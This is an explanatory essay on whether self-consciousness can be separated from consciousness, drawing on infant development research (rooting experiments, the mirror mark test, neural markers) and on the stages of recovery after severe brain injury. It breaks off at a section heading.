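# How self-awareness develops in childhood and returns after brain injury, and whether it can be separated from consciousness

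## What self-consciousness means and how a timeline could separate it from consciousness

Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as oneself. Consciousness here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which is having any experience at all, such as seeing, hurting or feeling cold. Healthy adults have both for most of the day, so studying them does not show whether one can occur without the other. Early childhood and recovery from severe brain injury are more useful because in both, consciousness seems to appear well before self-consciousness.

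When a one-year-old trips, bangs her forehead and screams, few people would doubt that it hurts. But until the 1980s, many clinicians believed that newborns could not consciously feel pain, and surgeons operated on them without anaesthesia, as *Infant Consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira, 2026) recounts. Evidence from behaviour and from the brain has since changed many experts' minds. If the one-year-old's father secretly dabs rouge on her nose and sets her in front of a mirror, she will probably look at her reflection with interest but leave her own nose alone. *Self-Consciousness* (Bermúdez, 2024) reports that children typically begin to pass this test, called the mirror mark test, between 18 and 24 months.

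Five weeks after a motorcycle crash, a 40-year-old man might be out of his coma, talking in sentences and complaining about his leg. When a nurse asks why he is in hospital, he might answer that he is at work and that nothing is wrong with him. *Confusion Assessment Protocol* (Ferri, Carannante and colleagues, 2025) describes patients in this phase as conscious and responsive but confused, with self-awareness still severely impaired. They may not know the date, the place or their situation.

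The girl and the man both look like cases of consciousness without self-consciousness. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "self-consciousness" means.

### The senses of the word

The words "as oneself" in the definition mean, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness*, that it has to be manifest to someone that she is the person she is aware of. Someone who sees an old photograph without realising that it shows her does not meet this condition, although she is aware of a person who happens to be herself. Bermúdez gives the example of Oedipus, who knew that the killer of Laius would meet a terrible fate long before he knew that he himself would. Only the second piece of knowledge changed what he did. The toddler at the mirror has a similar problem, because she has to take the marked face she sees as her own.

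But the word has several meanings. In *Consciousness*, the neurologist Zeman (2001) distinguished five, one of which combined detecting one's own sensations with recalling one's recent actions. A later version of his list separates these two, making six. *Self-consciousness in non-communicative patients* (Laureys, Perrin and Brédart, 2007) sets out the six roughly as follows, with examples added here.

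| Sense | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proneness to embarrassment | Awareness that other people are paying attention to oneself | Blushing when a room falls silent |
| Self-detection | Awareness of touches on the body, its position and inner state, one's own actions and emotions | Feeling hungry |
| Self-monitoring | Recalling what one has just done and predicting how well one will do | Expecting to forget a phone number |
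| Self-recognition | Recognising one's own body as one's own | Wiping off a smudge seen in a mirror |
| Awareness of awareness | Understanding oneself and others in terms of beliefs and desires | Realising that one was mistaken |
| Self-knowledge | Knowing oneself as the hero of a personal story, and reliving parts of it | Remembering a first day at school |

A one-year-old who feels her own hunger and steers her own spoon has a fair amount of self-detection but very little self-awareness in the other five senses of the term. Picolas (2020), in *Is the “Minimally Conscious State” Patient Minimally Self-Aware?*, draws the main dividing line between self-detection and those five. On his reading, only they require a person to represent herself as an object of thought or recognition.

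*Reflective self-consciousness* is thinking of or recognising oneself as oneself, including recognising oneself in a mirror and judging one's own abilities. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) analyse it (they write "reflexive") as ordinary attentive consciousness directed at oneself, together with metacognition, which is thought about mental states. In their example, a person can simply wish to go to Hamburg at the weekend. If she is also aware of having the wish, she can restrain it or weigh it against other wishes.

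The *autobiographical self* is a person's knowledge of their own life as extending through past, present and future. It corresponds to the last row of the table.

*Minimal self-awareness* is harder to define. It is the implicit sense that an experience is one's own. Some philosophers, mostly in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience as people live through it, think this sense is part of every experience, including seeing, remembering and imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* explains that they distinguish it from recognising one's reflection, using the word "I" or telling one's life story. If they are right, there can be no phenomenal consciousness without it, and according to the encyclopedia, this implies that every conscious animal has it too.

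Picolas identifies minimal self-awareness, a tacit awareness of one's body as the point from which one perceives and acts, with Zeman's self-detection. The two seem to match only loosely, because a nervous system can register posture or low blood sugar without any experience of either, whereas the phenomenologists' claim is only about experience. *I Me Mine* points out a further ambiguity, that "self-awareness" can mean an experience's awareness of itself or a subject's awareness of herself. An experience could be *for* someone, in that she is the one undergoing it, without her being aware of *herself* in having it.

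### The argument from timelines

With the terms in place, the reasoning behind the two cases is easy to state.

1. At time 1, a person is phenomenally conscious.
2. At time 1, that person is not self-conscious.
3. At time 2, that person is self-conscious.
4. So phenomenal consciousness does not require self-consciousness.

The times might be twelve months and two years of age for the girl, and five weeks and a year after the crash for the man. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish the conclusion, since a single case of consciousness without self-consciousness refutes the claim that consciousness always needs self-consciousness. Premise 3 serves as evidence, because if the girl passes the mark test at two, her failure at one was probably not due to a permanent obstacle such as poor eyesight.

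*The Self Course*, an article built around students' questions, gives the everyday example of a driver who changes lanes and stops at red lights without thinking about herself, until she suddenly realises that she is speeding. But she could have thought about herself at any moment. Picolas distinguishes the claim that experience requires an actual act of reflection from the claim that it requires the ability to reflect. The driver is evidence against only the first claim. Infants matter here because a conscious infant who cannot yet reflect at all would be evidence against both.

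The injured man is a less clear case than the infant because he could reflect for decades before the crash. Picolas raises the possibility that growing up with this ability transforms even the unreflective part of a person's experience. So the man may be conscious without reflecting, but his consciousness may still differ from that of a creature that had never reflected.

Premise 1 is also an inference, because infants cannot describe their experiences. Passos-Ferreira cautions that perception, learning and action sometimes occur without consciousness, so no single behaviour can settle whether an infant is conscious. Some theorists who tie consciousness to the representation of one's own mental states doubt that young infants are conscious at all. But most of the difficulties concern premise 2.

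Premise 2 normally rests on a failed test, and people fail tests for many reasons. The toddler may not understand how mirrors work, may not remember what her face usually looks like, or may see the mark and not care. The man has to understand the nurse's question, find words for an answer, and remember what she told him earlier. If he forgets every explanation of the crash within minutes, he will keep saying that nothing is wrong, however well he can think about himself. He also has to be able to move. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the pathways for movement leaves a person fully aware but able to communicate only with the eyes, and Laureys and colleagues stress that any bedside judgement of self-awareness depends on the patient's motor responses.

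Language is a means of reporting self-consciousness, but self-consciousness may also depend on it. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* describes awareness of oneself as largely dependent on preserved language, and cites Bennett and Hacker's view that people form the idea of a self using concepts that only language provides. If that is right, a patient who has lost language has also lost part of her self-consciousness; otherwise she may have lost only the means of showing it, and her silence would be the same in either case.

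Newen and Montemayor agree with those who think that self-consciousness does not require language, and they cite tests that use none. Besides the mirror test, they describe an experiment in which primates saw a picture and, after a delay, could either pick it out from four for a large reward or decline the test for a small one. The animals took the test after short delays but tended to decline it after long ones, as if they knew that they had forgotten the picture. The experimenters tried to exclude other cues for the choice. If this interpretation holds, the animals were monitoring their own memory without language, and a failed interview is weak evidence that a patient who cannot speak is unable to do the same.

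Suppose now that the girl really cannot recognise herself. The argument can still go wrong if "self-consciousness" changes its meaning along the way. The mark test measures self-recognition, not minimal self-awareness, so a phenomenologist who holds that every experience includes the latter can accept the girl's failure without giving up anything. Her case shows that consciousness does not require mirror self-recognition, but hardly any philosopher thought that it did. Extending this conclusion to reflective self-consciousness in general requires the assumption that the mirror is a good guide to it. Bermúdez regards this as an open question even for children who pass. They can map what they see in the mirror onto their own bodies, which may or may not mean that they are aware of themselves as subjects with a point of view.

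Research on brain-injured patients shows how easily the meaning of self-consciousness shifts. Laureys and colleagues reviewed patients' responses to their own name and face in terms of self-recognition. Six years later, *Looking for the Self in Pathological Unconsciousness* (Demertzi, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2013) reviewed responses to the same kinds of stimuli in terms of self-detection. Laureys and Brédart worked on both reviews. Picolas argues that such stimuli can reveal only reflective self-consciousness, since the patient has to grasp a particular name or face as her own, and that no test in use with these patients addresses minimal self-consciousness.

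Picolas suggests filling the gap by drawing on a 2004 brain-imaging study in which eleven healthy volunteers counted the red balls visible in a scene, either from their own viewpoint or from that of a figure on the screen. Different brain regions became active in the two conditions. If patients showed the own-viewpoint pattern, Picolas would take it as a sign of minimal self-awareness. However, a patient must already be capable of a great deal to follow an instruction to count from her own point of view, and she may still have a point of view even if she cannot follow it.

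### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a *dissociation* when one capacity is present and another is absent. In a single dissociation, some people have A without B, and in a double dissociation, other people also have B without A. Reading and writing are a standard example of a double dissociation. After a stroke, some people can write but cannot read what they have just written, while others can read but can no longer write.

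A double dissociation, with cases of A without B and of B without A, is much better evidence for two separate systems than a single dissociation. If all the known cases are of A without B, B may simply be the harder task and need more of the same resource. Children walk before they run, for example, but this doesn't show that running has its own machinery in the brain. Cases of B without A rule out this explanation, because if B only needed more of the same resource, anyone capable of B would also be capable of A.

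If consciousness always emerges first, a timeline can show periods of consciousness without self-consciousness but never the reverse. One good case is enough to show that consciousness does not require reflective self-consciousness, but this one-way pattern does not show that the two are separate systems. Reflective self-consciousness might be what ordinary consciousness becomes when more memory and attention support it. Newen and Montemayor hold a similar view, in which reflective self-consciousness is attentive consciousness with a special content and not a new kind of experience.

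Self-awareness without consciousness may be impossible. According to *The Self Course*, people cannot be self-aware while unconscious, with the possible exception of lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming. This exception arises only because *The Self Course* uses "consciousness" to mean being awake and responding to the surroundings. A dream is an experience, so lucid dreamers are phenomenally conscious and therefore not an exception.

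### The stages of recovery after severe brain injury

The timeline for children is measured in months of age, while the timeline for patients is a series of clinical states that doctors distinguish by what the patient does. Not every patient passes through all of these states, and some remain permanently in an early one.

Patients in a *coma* lie with their eyes closed, and nobody can wake them. Those who survive generally begin to wake up within two to four weeks.

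Doctors diagnose *unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* when a patient's eyes open and periods of waking and sleeping return, but the patient shows only reflexes. The older name, vegetative state, dates from 1972. A European task force proposed the new one in 2010, partly because "vegetative" had unpleasant overtones, according to *The self in disorders of consciousness* by Aubinet, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues. The newer name also does not imply that the patient is unaware. Picolas describes a woman who met every behavioural criterion for the vegetative state but was evidently aware, because her brain activity matched that of healthy people when researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and walking through her house. Doctors call the state chronic after three months, or after twelve if the cause was a physical blow. Recovery after that is rare but does happen.

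A patient enters the *minimally conscious state* when they show slight but definite signs of awareness that recur or last. Under criteria published in 2002, any one of four signs is enough: following a simple command, answering yes or no by word or gesture (correctly or not), speaking intelligibly, or acting purposefully in a way that reflexes cannot explain, such as following a moving object with the eyes. Since 2011, many clinicians have divided the state into "plus", for patients who follow commands or show other signs of language, and "minus", for those who do not.

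To *emerge* from the minimally conscious state, a patient must communicate functionally, for instance by answering questions reliably, or use objects for their intended purpose. The man with the motorcycle has reached this stage.

He is now in *post-traumatic amnesia*. Ferri and colleagues prefer the broader term "post-traumatic confusional state", because memory problems are only part of it. They give four core features: poor attention, disorientation, difficulty taking in and recalling new information, and symptoms that fluctuate over the day. Some patients also have delusions or confabulate, meaning they fill gaps in memory with false accounts they believe.

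*Later recovery* begins when the person is oriented again and keeps memories from one day to the next. Even then, some patients do not recognise their own deficits, a condition clinicians call impaired self-awareness.

Current medical definitions do not let us treat one early transition as the return of consciousness and a later one as the return of self-consciousness. A widely used definition, which Picolas quotes, makes consciousness "full awareness of the self and one's relationship to the environment". Doctors define the vegetative state as unawareness of self *and* environment, and the minimally conscious state by evidence of awareness of self *or* environment. In practice, they look for voluntary responses to things outside the patient. When they find none, they conclude that awareness of the environment is missing and, in the words of Laureys and colleagues, "hence it is assumed of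 self". They do not test self-awareness separately. A patient who squeezes a hand on request and a patient who only follows her own reflection in a moving mirror both count as minimally conscious, although only the second is responding to something that has anything in particular to do with herself.

The word "minimal" also means different things in the diagnosis and in "minimal self-awareness". As Picolas points out, clinicians use it for quantity, meaning that the patient shows few signs of awareness and shows them rarely. Philosophers use it for a different kind of self-awareness, which a fully alert adult has as much as anyone else.

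## Newborns: signs of consciousness and the sense of one's own body

Newborns seem like good candidates for consciousness without self-consciousness, since few people suppose that a day-old baby thinks about herself. But newborns have little control over their bodies, so it is harder to show anything about them than about older children. Some psychologists also think babies have a sense of self from birth, partly because of how they respond to a touch on the cheek.

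### Evidence that newborns are conscious

The surgeons who operated on babies without anaesthesia saw them flinch and cry. Many clinicians attributed these reactions to spinal reflexes and thought the newborn nervous system was too immature for conscious pain. But Passos-Ferreira points out that newborns' responses go beyond spinal reflexes. Pain also affects automatic functions such as heart rate, and the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, responds too. In 2015, Goksan and colleagues scanned babies and adults and found that pain produced overlapping brain activity in both.

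A response in the cortex shows that more than a spinal reflex is involved. It does not prove that the baby feels anything, because much activity in the adult cortex is also unconscious. Researchers have therefore tested babies for a more specific brain response, which adults show when they report seeing or hearing something but not otherwise.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, Kouider, Stahlhut and colleagues (2013) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months as they watched faces flash up on a screen, masked by other images. At first the faces appeared too briefly for even an adult to notice, and then they stayed up for longer. In adults, a late brain response appears at about the point where they start to report seeing a face. In the infants, a late response also rose sharply around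 the expected threshold instead of growing steadily with exposure time. At five months it was weak and began about 900 milliseconds after the face appeared. In the older infants it was stronger and began at around 750 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for the similar response in adults.

Other scientists disputed the finding, as Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains* reported at the time. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants*, a 2015 experiment that also used masked images, notes a link between the late wave and recognition memory. In infants, the wave might therefore be a sign that the brain has matched a face to a stored one, whether or not the infant consciously saw it. The finding also may not apply to newborns, who are much less developed than five-month-olds.

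Researchers have tested younger babies with sounds. A baby hears the same short series repeatedly, for example four identical tones followed by a different one. A listener who has learned the pattern expects the different tone and is surprised when the fifth tone matches the other four. Noticing this change requires tracking the pattern across several series, not just comparing each tone with the one before. According to Passos-Ferreira, in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (2024), awake, attentive adults show a late brain response to the surprise, but adults who are asleep, inattentive or in a coma do not. She reports that Basirat and colleagues found a similar response in three-month-olds, and that Moser and colleagues found one in awake newborns in their first week of life.

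This response is probably the best laboratory evidence that newborns are conscious, because it seems to disappear in adults when they lose consciousness. Passos-Ferreira accepts that babies might detect the change unconsciously, but says nobody has observed unconscious detection of this kind elsewhere. One clear case of it in an unconscious patient would weaken her argument considerably.

She also cites two weaker signs. In adults, one set of brain networks is active when the mind wanders and another when attention turns outwards, and activity in one falls as it rises in the other. Newborns have both sets, and the two alternate in the same way, though less strictly. But the networks can also be present in people who are not conscious. The other sign is the *attentional blink*. Adults who have just noticed one image in a rapid stream tend to miss a second that follows 200 to 500 milliseconds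 later, and this happens only if they consciously saw the first. Five-month-olds miss a second face that appears up to about 1,200 milliseconds after the first. Some researchers doubt that the effect is a true attentional blink before six months.

The main evidence against early consciousness also concerns vision. If an object flashes up and four dots then surround the place where it was, adults often fail to see the object. Nakashima and colleagues found that the dots do not have this effect on infants under seven months. The usual explanation for the effect in adults is that the dots interrupt feedback from higher visual areas of the brain to lower ones, so infants may be unaffected because they lack this feedback. According to recurrent processing theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, there is no conscious vision without it.

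Passos-Ferreira gives three possible explanations for this result. Young infants may not see consciously, the theory may be wrong, or infants may have an early kind of feedback that is enough for conscious vision and lack only the later kind that the dots disrupt. She thinks the third explanation would suit the theory's supporters best, though she calls it somewhat speculative. Even if young infants don't see consciously, they might still consciously hear or feel pain. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that newborns are conscious, but all of it depends on assuming that a sign of consciousness in adults means the same thing in a brain that is much slower and still growing.

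### When consciousness begins

The usual argument that consciousness begins before birth is based on the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes most sensory signals on to the cortex. Many neuroscientists think consciousness needs a working connection between the two. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, date the connection to around week 25 of pregnancy, and other estimates range from week 24 to 26. But the connection is only thought to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient, so this date is the earliest that consciousness could begin. Researchers also disagree about when the connection starts to work. Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, notes that some put this as late as the end of the first year.

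Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, argue that consciousness depends on two systems in the upper brainstem rather than on the cortex. They think consciousness is fundamentally feeling, such as pain or hunger. One of the systems keeps the brain awake, and damage to it causes coma. The other, a column of grey matter around a fluid-filled channel, makes experience pleasant or unpleasant. They also cite children born without cerebral hemispheres who still respond to pain, recognise familiar people and prefer some music to other music.

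Sal-Sarria and colleagues place the start of consciousness in the last three months of pregnancy. The brainstem matures well before the cortex, which might suggest a much earlier date, but they judge the evidence from weeks 23 to 28 too weak for a strong claim. By the last three months, the fetus has regular cycles of sleeping and waking, takes an interest in new events and withdraws from unpleasant stimuli. Their date is compatible with the one that many cortical theorists accept, although the two camps disagree about almost everything else. Sleep–wake cycles add little to the case, since patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome also have them, and some of those patients may have no experience.

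Reissland reviews behaviour that seems less automatic. Between 24 and 36 weeks, fetuses increasingly open their mouths before their hand arrives, as if they anticipated the touch. In another study, fetuses whose mothers had swallowed capsules of kale powder made more crying faces than fetuses whose mothers had taken carrot, but they made fewer at 36 weeks than at 32. A month after birth, the babies reacted more favourably to whichever of the two smells they had met in the womb. They had evidently learned something, but learning can be unconscious, and Reissland herself says that the basic difficulty is distinguishing a reflex from an intentional action.

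Moser and colleagues also found the late response to unexpected sounds in fetuses older than 35 weeks. Passos-Ferreira argues that anyone who accepts this evidence for newborns should probably accept it for fetuses, but she also mentions that chemicals in the womb sedate the fetus and may prevent consciousness. These views are difficult to reconcile, because if late fetuses detect the change in the pattern while too sedated to experience anything, then detecting it does not require consciousness, and the case for newborns loses its best evidence. If the response is a good sign of consciousness, then at least some fetuses are conscious some of the time.

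Lagercrantz, a paediatrician, thinks that consciousness begins at birth. During delivery, a small nucleus in the brainstem releases a surge of noradrenaline, and within seconds the baby is alert and crying. Koch similarly suggested in *What Do Babies Really Know?* that the events of birth, including the first breath, might trigger the first experience, and that before then a fetus might feel no more than an adult does in deep, dreamless sleep. Sal-Sarria and colleagues reply that a fetus's behaviour and brain activity respond to stimulation well before delivery. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Koch, because sleeping adults also respond to stimulation.

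Other researchers think consciousness begins after birth. Some place its start in the first six months, when the brain signs described above mature. Others place it later still because they hold that consciousness depends on more advanced thinking, such as representing one's own mental states, which higher-order theories require.

### The rooting experiments

When someone strokes a newborn's cheek, the baby usually turns her head towards the touch and opens her mouth. This *rooting reflex* helps babies to feed. Rochat and Hespos (1997), in *Differential rooting response by neonates*, used it to test whether babies distinguish their own touch from someone else's. They observed five newborns, all less than a day old, and 11 four-week-olds. Sometimes the experimenter touched the baby's cheek with an index finger, and sometimes the baby happened to bring her own hand to her cheek. *Perceived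 self in infancy* (Rochat and Striano, 2000) reports that the newborns rooted almost three times as often to the experimenter's finger as to their own hand. The four-week-olds rooted more often to their own hand.

When a baby touches her own face, she feels the touch in both her cheek and her hand, along with *proprioception*, the sense of where her limbs are and how they are moving. When someone else touches her cheek, she feels the touch only there. Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, calls the first experience "double touch" and stresses that only the baby herself can have it. He concludes that newborns already have a sense of their own body as one entity among others, which is the first of his five levels of self-awareness.

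Five babies is a small sample for a claim about newborns in general. The reversal at four weeks also means that the claim that babies tell the two touches apart does not predict which touch will get the stronger response. The reversal is still compatible with that claim, since a difference in either direction would show that babies tell them apart. Rochat and Hespos relate the change to learning and new goals. For instance, a four-week-old may have discovered that her hand is good to suck.

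Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, adapted the experiment for premature babies in a hospital in Grenoble. They enrolled 29 babies and excluded two because of problems with sleep. The remaining 27 were born between 24.1 and 34.7 weeks of gestation. They were on average 29 days old when tested, so a typical baby was still about five weeks short of her due date.

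Each baby had two sessions, in random order. In one, a paediatrician lightly touched the corner of the baby's mouth with a fingertip. In the other, the paediatrician guided the baby's own hand to the corner of the baby's mouth and slid it outwards along the cheek, because premature babies have weak muscle tone and need help. The researchers then noted movements of the head, mouth and tongue in each second of the videos.

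The researchers expected the babies to respond more strongly to the fingertip, as the newborns in the 1997 study had, but found the reverse. The babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues, with or without turning their heads, 35.7% of the time when their own hand touched them and 24.9% of the time when the fingertip did. They showed full rooting, turning towards the touch with an open mouth, 18.4% of the time with their own hand and 13.2% with the fingertip, a difference that was not statistically significant.

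Touraton and colleagues still conclude that premature babies distinguish self from non-self. They suggest that these babies behaved like the four-week-olds in the 1997 study because intensive care had already exposed them to a lot of touch around the mouth. If so, the pattern should be clearer in babies who had spent longer outside the womb, but the researchers found no such relationship. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because a study of 27 babies could easily have missed a modest relationship.

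The study's methods also call for some caution. It was not blinded. The researchers decided to recruit ten more babies after the result from the first 19 came close to the threshold for significance, which raises the risk of a false positive. Their p-value for the main result, 0.005, also matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, even though they had predicted the opposite direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.009, which is still low, so the choice of test does not account for the result.

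A bigger problem is that the two touches were physically different. A hand sliding along the cheek may be a stronger stimulus than a fingertip at the corner of the mouth. The paediatrician could have checked this by sliding a soft object of the same size along the cheek in the same way. Also, the paediatrician moved the babies' hands, so the babies had double touch but had not caused it. Even if they noticed a difference, it cannot have been between their own action and someone else's.

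### Whether self-touch involves a sense of self

Rochat and Striano acknowledge that if babies do respond differently to their own hand, they may only be discriminating between two patterns of sensation, neither of which means anything to them about themselves. But they argue that proprioception mainly carries information about one's own body, so a baby who responds to touch combined with proprioception is responding to information specific to herself.

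This shows that the signal carries information about the baby, but not that she takes it to be about herself. The woman who fails to recognise herself in an old photograph is also receiving information about herself. Even the immune system, which has no experience, constantly separates what belongs to the body from what does not. The newborns' behaviour also has a simpler explanation. When the brain commands the arm to move, it can predict the resulting sensation and dampen it, which is roughly why people find it hard to tickle themselves. A newborn with this mechanism would respond less to her own hand without representing a self. However, the mechanism does not explain why four-week-olds respond more to their own hand, and it could hardly have helped the premature babies, who did not move their own hands.

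Rochat and Striano propose an experiment that could help decide between the two readings. Babies lose interest in repeated things. Researchers could give them different experiences that all involve feedback from their own movements until their interest fades, then give them one without such feedback. If this revived their interest more than another experience with feedback did, it would suggest that babies sort experiences by whether their own body is involved, which is more than telling one sensation from another.

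Some later experiments suggest that babies respond to more than signals arriving at the same time. In a study by Filippetti and colleagues, newborns watched a video of another baby's face being stroked while someone stroked their own. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that they showed more interest when the strokes on the screen were in time with the ones they felt. They were less interested if the face was upside down, which suggests that the match had to involve something resembling their own body. But newborns prefer to look at upright faces anyway, so the orientation may have mattered for reasons unrelated to the self.

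There is more evidence by three months of age. Rochat and Morgan showed babies two live videos of their own legs. One showed the legs as the baby would see them when looking down. The other altered the view, for example so that a leg seemed to move in the wrong direction. In both videos the legs moved exactly when the baby moved them, so babies could not tell the videos apart by timing alone. Babies of three months and over looked longer at the altered view and kicked more while watching it. They could distinguish the two views only if they had some expectation of how their own legs should look when they moved. Rochat and Striano call this an implicit "protorepresentation" of the body.

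Having a map of one's body does not amount to being aware of oneself as oneself. Even Rochat and Striano treat these abilities as implicit and place explicit self-knowledge in the second year. So if the experiments show any kind of self-awareness, it is what Zeman calls self-detection. A conscious newborn with only this kind of self-awareness would be an example of consciousness without reflective self-consciousness, but not of consciousness without any self-awareness.

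The rooting experiments cannot settle whether newborns have minimal self-awareness either. Some philosophers think that it belongs to every experience. On their view, a baby who hears a door slam has it without comparing one touch with another. And a baby with no experiences at all might still root more to one touch than to the other. A difference in rooting would be evidence of minimal self-awareness only if the baby *felt* the difference, and researchers would have to know that she was conscious before they could know that.

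### What researchers believe

In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) surveyed people at two conferences in 2025. At a New York University meeting on infant consciousness, 94 of 360 registered participants replied, and at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in Crete, 153 of 775 did. Of the 247 respondents, 75% said that newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they are not, and 16% were agnostic or gave another answer. Philosophers were the most likely to say yes (83%), followed by psychologists (79%) and neuroscientists (66%).

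The survey also asked when consciousness and self-consciousness first develop.

| First develops | Consciousness | Self-consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks of gestation | 13% | 4% |
| From 24 weeks of gestation | 44% | 6% |
| At birth | 10% | 2% |
| In the first six months | 13% | 22% |
| At six months or later | 6% | 49% |
| Agnostic or other | 14% | 15% |

Of the 247 respondents, 186 said that newborns are conscious and 175 said that self-consciousness develops after birth. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers do not report how many people gave both answers, but at least 114 must have. So at least 46% of the sample think that babies are conscious before they are self-conscious.

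An influential 2023 review by Bayne and colleagues described a range of views on when consciousness begins, from about 24 weeks of gestation to around the first birthday. In the survey, 44% of respondents chose the late prenatal answer and only 6% chose six months or later, while another 13% chose a date earlier than any in the review's range.

But the survey cannot show who is right, and it is not a poll of specialists in infant consciousness. Only 34 respondents had written about both infants and consciousness, although 79% of them also said that newborns are conscious. Most people at both conferences did not reply, and those who did were mainly Western academics with enough interest to take part. Respondents may also attribute consciousness more readily than most people do, since 21% thought some plants have it.

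Some answers seem to depend on how the question was asked. When asked what kinds of experience newborns have, 87% chose sensory experience, more than had said newborns are conscious. The options did not include "none", so people who doubted newborns have experiences could only choose "agnostic/other" or leave the question blank.

The figures for self-consciousness are the hardest to interpret. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers defined "consciousness" for their respondents as subjective experience but deliberately left "self-consciousness" undefined, because definitions of such terms are controversial. Two people who agreed about what babies can do might therefore have answered differently. One might have answered "at birth" with a newborn's sense of her own body in mind, while the other answered "six months or later" because they were thinking of recognizing oneself in a mirror.

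Sal-Sarria and colleagues describe a similar split between two fields over when the self begins. Neuroscientists who study emotion tend to say that it begins when consciousness does, in the upper brainstem. Developmental psychologists have traditionally relied on the mirror task and dated the self to the second year of life. Sal-Sarria and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of that task, in which a young child who has always found herself inside her own body has to understand that she also appears somewhere else in space.

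## Toddlers and the mirror mark test

Most claims about when children become self-conscious rest on the mirror mark test. Bard, Todd and colleagues (2006), in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, trace it to independent work by two psychologists, Gordon Gallup, who published an experiment with chimpanzees and monkeys in 1970, and Beulah Amsterdam, who published one with human infants in 1972. Animal researchers have mostly followed Gallup's methods and assumptions, while those who study children have followed a different model. Researchers still don't agree on what passing or failing the test shows about a child.

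### Gallup's chimpanzees

Gallup wanted to know whether an animal with enough experience of mirrors would recognise its own reflection. As Gallup (1977) recounts in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, he kept each of several young, wild-born chimpanzees alone in a small cage with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, bobbing, calling and making threats. After two or three days this behaviour faded, and they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

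This convinced Gallup, but he expected other scientists to want something more objective. So he anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away and painted bright red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell, and he had tried it on his own skin to check that he could not feel it. After the chimpanzees woke up, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror. When he brought the mirror back, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often. Some also looked at their fingers afterwards or sniffed them.

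Gallup also marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and reacted to the reflection as if it were a stranger, so the first group must have learned to recognise themselves during the ten days. Monkeys of three species did not learn to do this in up to three weeks. In a later study, a macaque spent more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months and still gave no convincing sign of recognising itself. This failure is odd because monkeys understand mirrors well enough to learn to turn round and get food they see reflected. Gallup's 1970 report, quoted in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*, called the chimpanzees' performance "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form".

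By the mid-1990s, only chimpanzees and orangutans had shown this increase in touching, according to Heyes (1995), a psychologist who doubted that it demonstrated self-recognition. A year earlier, she had suggested that the chimpanzees touched themselves less without the mirror because they were still drowsy from the anaesthetic, and more with it because the drug was wearing off. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, reply that most researchers wait until the animals have fully recovered, sometimes for over 24 hours. They also cite an experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, who counted touches to both the marked and unmarked eyebrows and ears. The chimpanzees touched the marked ones almost exclusively. They did so soon after the mirror appeared and then lost interest, whereas a drug wearing off should have produced a gradual rise. This seems to rule out the anaesthetic as an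 explanation, but it doesn't resolve Heyes's wider doubts about what the touching means.

### Amsterdam's infants and the usual ages

Amsterdam tested 88 infants aged 3 to 24 months. She did not need to anaesthetise the children, because the mother could dab rouge on the side of the child's nose, as *Just Before I Recognize Myself* describes. From about 6 to 12 months, the babies typically treated the reflection as a playmate, smiling and babbling at it. In the second year, many became wary and withdrew from the mirror, and some began to look shy or embarrassed. Among those aged 20 to 24 months, 65% recognised themselves.

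Gallup and his co-authors call Amsterdam's version less rigorous than the original. One obvious weakness is that an awake child can feel a hand on her face. *Fronto-temporoparietal connectivity and self-awareness in 18-month-olds* (Bulgarelli, Blasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a careful procedure meant to avoid this problem. An experimenter plays with the toddler, blowing bubbles, and draws her attention to the mirror until she has looked at her own face at least three times. The experimenter then pretends to wipe the toddler's nose and leaves a dot of lipstick on her cheek. They play in front of the mirror again until the toddler has looked at herself at least three more times, and the experimenter may ask "Who is that?" up to five times. The parent stays out of the mirror's view, because a toddler who sees her mother's reflection might use it to work out whose the other reflection is.

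Laboratories also score the test differently. Bulgarelli and colleagues passed toddlers who touched the marked cheek, the nose or even the other cheek, and classified those who said their own name without touching their face as ambiguous. In *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, which followed much the same procedure, children passed if they touched the mark, said their own name or used a first-person pronoun.

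The usual range of 18 to 24 months describes Western children, and even they vary a lot. *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition during the first two years* used Amsterdam's checklist of behaviours with 77 infants and found that 52% of those aged 19 to 24 months recognised themselves. When Bulgarelli and colleagues tested toddlers who were all within a few weeks of 18 months, slightly under half passed, so failing at 20 months is ordinary. Edison tested 90 children between 15 and 23 months old and found that they recognised themselves in the mirror before they began to use personal pronouns, and only later recognised themselves in photographs.

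### What a child needs in order to pass

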